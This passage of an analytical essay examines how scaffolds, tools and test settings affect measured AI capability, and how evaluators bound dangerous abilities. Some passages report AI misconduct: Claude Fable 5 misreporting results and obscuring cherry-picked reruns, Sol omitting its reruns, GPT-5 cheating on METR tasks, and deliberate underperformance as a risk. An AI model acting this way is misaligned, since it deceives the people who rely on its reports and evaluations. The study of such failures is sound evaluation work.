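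A third possibility is that the tools made a difference, because the scaffolds did not all have the same ones. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct was the worst scaffold on Level 2 for every model except Haiku, but these gaps mix the effect of the tools with the effect of the loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and their Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. Gemini is an exception, since it is a strong model and still scored 11 points higher when it planned once and then executed.

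Tools are part of a model's setting, so the 28 points are still an effect of Opus's setting, but they are much weaker evidence that Opus needed somebody to organise its work.

The software fault also makes the figure less certain. Partway through, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library did not recognise, which spoiled 314 runs, all of them using Claude models with one of the two planning scaffolds. The gap for Opus on Level 2 is 14 points if every unfinished run counts as a wrong answer, and about 31 if every run the fault spoiled would have been right. The fault tended to occur in long runs, which were probably on harder questions, so leaving those runs out may make the planning scaffolds look better than they are.

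Starace also turned off the models' reasoning, because its cost was hard to predict. A model that reasons at length may well make its own plan and benefit less from a separate planner, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use.

### Are several agents better than one?

In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one model plays every role in a small team. Compared with ReAct, the scaffold raised Level 2 scores by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but by only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and these two smaller gains could be chance. Starace concludes that the benefit depends more on the model's family than on its strength.

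Teams often do better simply because they spend more. Starace recorded what each scaffold used but did not hold it equal. The team did not write more, at least. On Level 2 it averaged about 3,100 tokens of output per attempt, compared with 4,800 for ReAct, and made 9 tool calls instead of 22. It also recovered more often. When a tool failed partway through, the team still reached the right answer 57 percent of the time, against 38 percent for ReAct. But a model's bill also includes the text it reads, and Sonnet's team was the most expensive combination on Level 2, at $1.20 per right answer. (Without the faulty runs it cost 97 cents and was still the most expensive.)

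For Opus and Sonnet, the rater and the revised plans seem to have added very little, because planning once and then executing worked almost as well. Haiku benefited a great deal from the team. A weaker model may need feedback and revision more, or it may have trouble following a long plan from a fresh start.

A fair test of teamwork would give a single agent and a team the same total resources, for example one agent with an hour against three agents with 20 minutes each. Suppose an hour-long attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time and a 20-minute attempt 40 percent. If the three agents can recognise a right answer, they reach 78 percent, as in the earlier calculation. If they have to pick one of their three answers at random, they stay at 40 percent and the single agent does better. The 78 percent is also optimistic, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. On these numbers,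 a team is worth having mainly where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

### Scores move, rankings mostly hold

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tried to save money by running an agent on some of a test's tasks and predicting how it would do on the full test. The study used results from eight tests, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In one version, Ndzomga fitted the prediction method to agents that used other scaffolds, then applied it to agents whose scaffold had been left out of the fitting.

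Predictions of the actual scores got much worse when the scaffold was new. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, fell to 0.65, from 0.90 when the data could include other agents with the same scaffold.

The predicted order of the agents stayed more accurate. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of agents that a prediction puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). With a new scaffold and the best choice of tasks for each test, τ was 0.80. The share of pairs in the right order was therefore (0.80 + 1)/2, or 90 percent.

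If a new scaffold adds ten points to every agent's score, the predicted scores will all be ten points too low, but the predicted ranking will still be correct.

But this does not show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga ranked agents, each a model paired with a scaffold, and asked whether fewer tasks would give the same ranking as the whole test. Seven of the eight tests also had only two scaffolds each. Starace's table compares models across scaffolds, and a different model leads with each one. GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, Opus with the team of three roles, and Gemini with planning first. Opus's lead is small and disappears if the faulty runs count as wrong, but Gemini goes from 7 points behind GPT-5.5 to 4 points ahead.

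### From the gap of 2024 to the gaps of 2026

Researchers estimated such gains well before anyone ran a controlled comparison. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating better training data. To compare improvements across different tasks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would raise the score by the same amount. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Light further training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

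These figures come from published results rather than new experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish improvements that work. They also depend on the task. Giving a model a calculator might improve its long multiplication as much as an enormous amount of extra training would, but it wouldn't help with translation.

The best-known gap from that period concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on SWE-bench Verified. The test has 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects, and an agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. According to Starace, Pimpale and colleagues reported in 2025 that the model solved 33 percent of the tasks with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot, so the lower score understated its ability on this test by nearly half.

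Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best models would score 55 percent by early 2026 with little elicitation and 85 percent with a lot. Progress was faster. In May, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 455* that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter, considers the test effectively used up because some of the remaining failures probably reflect errors in the test itself. A better scaffold can now add at most about 6 points, so the old gap has closed for the best models, but only because the test has few tasks left that they fail.

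The gaps are still large on harder tests from 2026. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can program the rules of video games, and compares three widely used coding scaffolds, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. One model, Qwen-3.8-Max, solved 26 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 44 percent with another. This difference is more informative than a comparison with a bare loop would be, because all three scaffolds are products that people use for real work. The best combination of model and scaffold solved 53 percent. Some combinations had the same success rate but differed 25-fold in cost.

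*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting shifted the score of GPT-4o, an older model, by 27 points. This deserves much less weight, since 27 points is four tasks out of 15, and the result could move by 13 points between identical runs. However, ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models tested, which agrees with most of Starace's Level 2 results.

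The clearest recent example concerns memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Models are scored on how many moves they need compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 13.3 percent on the public games.

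The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began dropping the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

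OpenAI sells access to these settings, so it had an interest in the result. But MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called the result "real and useful". François Chollet, who created the test series, would allow general settings that any customer can turn on but not a scaffold built with knowledge of the test. This is a practical way to distinguish unlocking an ability from supplying it. Keeping a model's own notes counts as unlocking because it gives the model no information about the games.

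### Do later models absorb what scaffolds once added?

ARC Prize's later results suggest it is only partly true that scaffolds are a temporary aid and that the gap will close on its own as each new model does by itself what the previous one needed a scaffold for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, with one that also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. "Effort" is how much the model reasons before each move.

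| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Keeps reasoning and summarises | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

Even with the standard scaffold, Astra scored as high as 62.7 percent, well above the 38.3 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with help. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but Astra, the newer model, evidently needs less help to reach a given level.

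The gap did not close, however. Astra gained 36 points from the better scaffold at maximum effort, and Sol had gained 25. With its reasoning preserved, Astra solved nearly everything however little it thought before each move. Without it, more thinking usually helped, presumably because the model could rebuild some of what the scaffold had discarded. That was an expensive way to make up for a bad memory. At maximum effort the standard scaffold cost about $26,000 to run and the better one about $17,000. (Astra did worse with low effort than with none, which is odd, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.)

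The gap may persist partly because developers train models to work with a particular kind of scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept and long conversations summarised, and runs them the same way in its products. A scaffold that does neither puts the model in conditions that were rare in its training. Some of the apparent gain from a good scaffold may therefore reflect the harm done by an unfamiliar one, and later models could become more dependent on the kind of scaffold they were trained with.

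Whether a model can learn to do without a scaffold probably depends on what the scaffold provides. Developers can train a model to make a plan or to check the format of its answer. The differences between the two planning scaffolds were small for Opus and Sonnet, which suggests that these models gained little from extra supervision. But training cannot let a model open a file it has no access to or reread text that the scaffold has deleted.

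Models are also starting to do the engineer's part of the work. When ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict where the guards would walk. An engineer still had to provide a place to run the code, but did not need to know anything about mazes.

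This matters for the rate condition, which requires a scaffold to be ready before the next model replaces the one it was built for. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less for the others. If models can write most of their own tools within a session, much of that delay disappears.

### A claimed overhang in cybersecurity

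In *Import AI 438* (December 2025), Clark argued that AI had a capability overhang in cybersecurity, citing a study in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a real university network. With a scaffold the researchers had designed for the task, AI performed at about the professionals' level, while agents using three existing scaffolds found nothing. Some versions with the new scaffold cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

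Clark concluded that current systems are more powerful than they appear, and that people who are good at managing other people may be good at building scaffolds. The study supports the first claim for this kind of work. But the contrast with the existing scaffolds exaggerates how much ability was hidden, because two of the three scored zero by refusing the task, which is little evidence of whether they could do it. The comparison also involved only ten people and one network.

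### When more help made little difference

A good scaffold does not always make a modern model much better. *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents on calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. A fuller package of tools and instructions raised some of the low scores but not the best ones. On the hardest task, calculating how a material deforms under stress, the best scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. A store of lessons from earlier attempts made no detectable difference. The study covers only two models and two packages, but its results fit the pattern seen with Opus and Haiku, in which extra structure can improve a poor performance without improving the best one.

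A much more generous setting also did not help two models invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars. The models had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training, run the experiments and write up the results. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or could use the internet.

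On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the luckiest. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 claimed that its method improved performance, but it didn't. Fable 5 had also repeated runs, which it described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own repeated runs.

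An earlier study found much the same with a different kind of task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents received the central question of an unpublished research paper. They had six days, their own computer and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. MINT Research reports that the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what would be worth publishing, stuck with approaches that weren't working and drifted from their instructions.

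The graders knew the questions intimately and were hardly neutral, and two papers are a small sample. But when the team tried a different model in a different scaffold, it failed in nearly all the same ways, which suggests that the failures didn't come from a quirk of one scaffold.

These results don't prove that the models lacked the ability. Someone may yet build a scaffold that makes a model question its first idea and drop a failing approach, and both studies would then look like early failures of elicitation. Epoch AI's follow-up tests make that less likely for its task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 still fell short of the human result, although their training data probably included the method behind it. Fable 5 also fell short, even though it had the computers, the time and the text of the paper describing the method.

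## What a test in one fixed setting can show

A model that fails with the published method in front of it, as Claude Fable 5 did, probably lacks the ability. Few failed tests are such good evidence. More often, a tester tries a model in one setting, the model fails, and somebody concludes that it cannot do the task. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The setting was close to the best one available.
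2. The model tried to do the task.
3. The test tasks represent the ability in question.
4. Settings will not improve while people are using the model.

Any of the four can be false. The difficulty is easiest to see in a simple sum:

best attainable score = test score + elicitation gap

The gap between a model's test score and its best attainable score cannot be negative, because the tester's setting is itself one of the attainable ones. A model that solves 30 percent of the tasks in a test can therefore solve at least 30 percent under some attainable conditions, provided it did not cheat, get lucky or remember the answers. But it might solve more under other conditions, so testers cannot treat 30 percent as a maximum without a separate reason to think the gap is small.

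Even for that one setting, the result is uncertain because of chance. A model that fails all 20 of its attempts at a task might still have a success rate of 14 percent, since a model with that rate has a 5 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. (For n failures, the corresponding rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.) At a 14 percent success rate, a user who made 20 more attempts and could recognise a success would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

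### Papers about yesterday's models

The setting can make a large difference. On the harder GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. Published research often uses models and other settings that are far from the best available.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, selected from 112,303 search results dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They compared the models in each paper with the most capable model available to the public when the researchers ran their tests. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150.

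The median paper was 10.45 points behind in the main comparison of 12,668 papers, which is more than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The 10.45-point gap may be an overestimate. Only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. If they dated a test too late, they compared its model with rivals that didn't exist when the test was run. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But researchers who report their dates may be more careful about which model they use, so the true figure for all papers could lie between the two. The typical paper is behind on either figure, but how far behind is much less certain.

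Readers often can't tell what else was missing from the setting. Only 21.2 percent of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet about half of all abstracts contained conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract states that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper repeats it, and a doctor reasonably concludes that AI cannot diagnose patients.

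Small shortcomings also add up. If a test falls short of the best setting in nine ways, and each lowers the model's performance by 5 percent, the model achieves 63 percent of what it could (0.95⁹). If each lowers it by 10 percent, the model achieves 39 percent. These figures hold if the losses are independent, but in practice one improvement can partly make up for the lack of another.

The audit doesn't show that any particular conclusion was wrong, because nobody repeated the tests with better models. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a conclusion can be right even if the model tested was far from the frontier. A current model with every tool might fail at the same diagnoses.

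Testers keep a setting fixed so that they can compare old models with new ones, but the comparison may also become less relevant to how people actually use the new ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. One possible reason is that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

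### What the 82 percent measures

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance". The 82% is an average reduction in errors, and it depends on a judge that nobody has. It does not mean that models could do five times as much as tests suggest.

Fowler and colleagues ran 21 models ten times each on every question in 16 tests. They compared the best single model on each test with what a user could achieve by combining all 21.

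| What the user has | Average score | Average reduction in errors | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best single model for each test | 82.4% | none | $0.17 |
| Advance knowledge of the best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| One run of every model and a perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| Ten runs of every model and a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

In the last row, a question counts as solved if any of 210 attempts is right. This assumes a free judge that always recognises the right answer. On LeetCode, a set of programming problems, the best single model solved 79.1 percent and the 210 attempts together solved 93.9 percent. Errors fell from 20.9 to 6.1 percent, or by about 71 percent. The 82 percent figure is the average of 16 such reductions.

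That way of averaging gives a lot of weight to tests on which models already scored close to 100 percent. On one Python test, the score rose from 97.4 to 100 percent, which counts as a 100 percent reduction in errors. Averaging the scores first gives a smaller reduction of 73 percent, with errors falling from 17.6 to 4.8 percent and the average score rising by about 13 points.

Picking the best of many runs can inflate the result in two ways, and Fowler and colleagues correct for one of them. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time. If a researcher runs each once and keeps the better result, the pair will seem to succeed 75 percent of the time, but a user who has to choose a model beforehand will still be right only half the time. The 54 percent figure includes a correction for this. The correction was small on average, lowering the combined score from 89.4 to 88.8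 percent, though it lowered the score on one coding test by 4.5 points. Fowler and colleagues admit that ten runs are few for estimating the correction.

The 82 percent figure has a different problem, because a perfect judge can turn guesses into right answers. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions with four choices. Someone who guessed at random 21 times on the same question would pick the right choice at least once 99.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.75²¹). With a perfect judge choosing among their answers, the 21 models scored 100 percent with one run each, so that score is no evidence that any of them knew the answers to the questions the best model missed. Under the measure of latency based on how much information the help contains, the judge may be supplying the whole answer to such a question.

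Gains in writing programs are better evidence of unused ability, because random guessing is almost useless there and a user can often check a program by running it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line, the score rose from 41 to 74 percent, but the cost rose from $2.61 to about $123 a task.

The abstract describes the comparison as "at matched cost", which fits the 54 percent figure but not the 82 percent one, where the average cost is 55 times as high. Fowler and colleagues expect that trying models one at a time and stopping at the first success would be much cheaper, which is plausible. None of these figures measures the elicitation gap of a single model, because part of the gain comes from one model having information that another lacks.

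### When a model doesn't really try

A model can fail without seriously attempting the task. It may refuse, misread the instructions or stop after the first error, and a grading program that records only right and wrong will give it the same zero as a model that made a full attempt and failed. In the cybersecurity study, two of the three existing scaffolds found nothing because the agents refused.

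Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes less obvious reasons a model might score below its ability. A model trained to help with anything may still be somewhat reluctant to do harmful tasks. It may also imitate how a person would do a task when another method would suit it better. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Further training on human examples might teach an agent to check less and so do worse. Models could also underperform deliberately. Testers can look for this by reviewing a model's reasoning, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes for GPT-5.

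The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating. Testers who read only the failures would miss them, so they have to check the successes too.

### Time horizons and the length of a task

Even with full effort from the model and a good setting, a test's tasks may not represent the ability people care about. IBM's isolated questions, for example, probably made small models look worse at picking numbers out of a text than they were. Unrepresentative tasks can also make an ability look greater than it is.

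METR tries to relate its tasks to ordinary work by measuring how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

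The standard calculation assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes half of four-hour tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can safely leave the model to do four hours of work unsupervised.

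A time horizon is a lower bound with respect to the setting, because a better scaffold could raise it. Errors in the human times, however, can make it too high or too low. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR takes the human time for a task only from people who finished it. Leaving out those who failed makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, and counting them raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than usual by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of four hours could really be 1.7 or 9.2 hours.

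The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, because the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were better on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Above that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

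### Why the measuring gets harder

A test can show where a model's ability ends only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons had taken people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, testers know only that its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks.

METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, horizons would grow from eight hours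 to 32 in eight months, so new tasks would soon be too short.

Long tasks are expensive to use in tests because people have to do them first. The online essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. This would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding task design.

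Open-ended tasks are harder still, because a program can't grade them. Newsroom America describes two of METR's attempts. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks whose answers a program can check are the easiest both to train on with reinforcement learning and to test. A high score on them may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does work that needs judgement.

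### Settings that improve after the test

An accurate test result can go out of date, even if the tester chose a good setting and suitable tasks. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks in January, and in June somebody publishes a scaffold that lets the model solve 45 percent. The model is now more dangerous than the January result suggests.

The developer can repeat the test with the new scaffold, and can restrict the model if necessary as long as it runs only on the developer's own computers. The developer cannot take back a model that anyone can download. As Redwood Research puts it, no developer can assemble a team that stands in for "the entirety of the ML research community."

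The essay therefore limits most of its argument to cases where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. For a changing setting, it suggests dividing time into short fixed periods and testing again in each one. This works only if tests happen more often than important improvements, a requirement similar to the rate condition for farming. For example, testing every six months helps little when a scaffold takes two weeks to build.

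### Passing once and passing every time

People can also make the opposite error and conclude from one success that a model will do a task reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

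The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and given several tries, these models got at least one right answer in every group. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 points.

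These models could mostly do the tasks, so their failures are better evidence of how consistently they used the ability than of whether they had it. Such failures matter more in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time has only a 54 percent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, if mistakes are independent and it never catches one.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam excludes easy questions that those models always got right. It also tests models in only one fixed setting, where they answer in a single turn without tools. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of their wrong answers, and thinking for longer helped much less with those than with text. A tool for enlarging part of a picture might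 help more, in which case 85.8 percent is a lower bound on how reliable these models can be.

A model can also do very well on tests and still fall short at ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) grade models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to human colleagues. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

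An index made mostly of tests that a program can grade might easily miss weaknesses in judgement or thoroughness. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that test scores can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are. Epoch AI's work tasks are also limited, since they all come from one small organisation.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why test scores may overstate how much useful work models can do. Designers often build tests to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the difference. The tasks that models can do with 80 percent success are 33 times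 shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than test scores imply. These ratios are rough because they rely on converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons, but the gap would still be large if they were a few times too high.

A test in one setting can both underrate a model's best performance and overrate its usual performance. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with the accounts needs to know how often it fails, while a person worried that a criminal could use it to build a weapon needs to know whether it ever succeeds with expert help.

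### How evaluators try to close the gap

When evaluators test for dangerous abilities, they try to find the best setting themselves. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, standardised this work. Its researchers start with a baseline, so that they can measure what each change adds, and run a small pilot study. They look for major failures, such as an agent that can't open its tools, and fix them. They then try prompting methods until none seems likely to help further. They also use separate tasks for improving a scaffold and for the final score, because otherwise they might build a scaffold that works only on the test.

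The institute's staff share negative as well as positive results, which keeps colleagues from repeating failed attempts and makes the lower bound more informative. If ten serious attempts to improve a score have failed, the remaining gap is probably smaller than if nobody had tried. This is not certain, however, and the institute itself describes elicitation as partly a craft.

The best setting to test also depends on who will use the model. A lone criminal may have little skill at building scaffolds, or none, and little money for computing, whereas a government may have plenty of both. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer that hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse a model. If the contractors are more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists the developer worries about, their best result is a reasonable upper limit on what those terrorists could do with the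 same methods. The limit doesn't apply to a better-staffed attacker, or to the same terrorists after someone publishes a better method.

That is the most promising way to get from a failed test to an upper bound. It replaces the claim that a model can't do something with the narrower claim that certain people, with certain resources, can't get the model to do it. The tasks still have to represent the real danger. Developers can rarely test the harmful act itself, so they use similar or easier tasks and have to estimate what the results mean for the harmful act.

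Developers can also add a safety margin, since no search for the best setting is complete. Suppose a company needs stronger protections once a model can solve 50 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. If better scaffolds have typically added up to 20 points within a year of a model's release, the company should strengthen its protections when the model reaches 30 percent on the company's own test. A margin based on past gains could still be too small. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a new scaffold added more than 20 points.

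Early company policies combined margins with retesting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements in further training and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in further training. These intervals were a reasonable guess at how fast settings change, but a scaffold that appeared a month after an assessment could be in use for months before the next one. Both companies have since revised their policies.

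The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, addresses the same problems. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to draw out a model's capabilities as well as people misusing it realistically could, and to test it with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use. They also agree to leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model's capabilities and for improvements made after testing. The code doesn't set the margin at a specific number of points, so its size depends largely on how developers and regulators judge each case.

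### Reporting that a model failed

Most researchers who report a failure can't spend months looking for a better setting, but they can still tell readers how far to trust the result. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for this. Much of it covers facts the researchers already know, such as the exact model version, the test date, and whether reasoning and tools were on.

How much researchers search matters as much as the final setting, because a reader would interpret a score of zero after one prompt very differently from a score of zero after 50. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a paper on simulating societies with language models, recommends reporting how many configurations the researchers tried and how often they ran each one. Researchers who try only a few configurations can miss the best result, and running each one only a few times leaves the result uncertain.

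A careful report would also specify whether the model failed by refusing, running out of time or producing wrong answers, and whether people can do the tasks under similar conditions. Its conclusion should refer to the model tested rather than to AI in general.

An invented report of this kind might read as follows. Between 2 and 13 March, a named version of a model attempted 40 tasks in planning laboratory experiments, with reasoning turned on, a search tool, a place to run code and two hours for each task. It solved none of them. The testers tried three scaffolds, read every transcript and fixed a formatting fault that had spoiled six runs. Their second week of work on the prompts made no difference. Four out of five trained biologists solved most of the tasks within the same time limit. In this setting, the model's true success rate on such tasks is probably below 7 percent, and the testers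 will repeat the test in three months or when a better scaffold appears. These details would help a reader in June judge whether the result still applied, which they could not do from the statement "AI cannot plan experiments" alone.

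## Does the comparison between early farmers and AI models hold?

The comparison between early farmers and AI models is an argument by analogy. People could have farmed long before they did, but some condition was missing, and when it arrived, farming began in many places within a few thousand years. AI models also have abilities they don't show. For example, a model may fail a test and then pass it a few months later with a better scaffold. So when the right tools or scaffolds arrive, models may suddenly become more capable in many fields at once.

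| Step in the argument | Early farmers | AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is present | People could probably have learned to farm by 60,000 years ago | A trained model could do a task it now fails | People still had to invent farming, while a model may need only a tool |
| A condition is missing | A steady climate, and perhaps villages and stores | Tools, a scaffold, a bigger budget or a user who asks | Nobody could change the climate, but engineers can change a scaffold in days |
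| The condition arrives | The ice age ends | Someone builds the tool or pays for more computing | A new model often arrives at the same time |
| Many places change quickly | At least seven regions start farming | Several companies' models succeed within months | The regions had no contact, but the companies watch each other closely |

The last row weakens the comparison most. Separate starts are good evidence that farming had a shared cause because early farming peoples could not have copied each other, as AI companies can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI used its newest model to work on the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. Two companies succeeding in the same month is much weaker evidence of a shared outside condition than two continents starting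 to farm in the same millennium.

### Engineers search for the missing condition

AI engineers deliberately look for settings that improve their models, whereas ice-age foragers did not create the steadier Holocene climate and could not have known that it would make farming possible. If a change would greatly improve a model and takes few resources to make, someone will probably find it within months. The abilities that stay hidden for long should therefore mostly be ones that need a setting that takes a lot of resources or one that nobody thinks to try.

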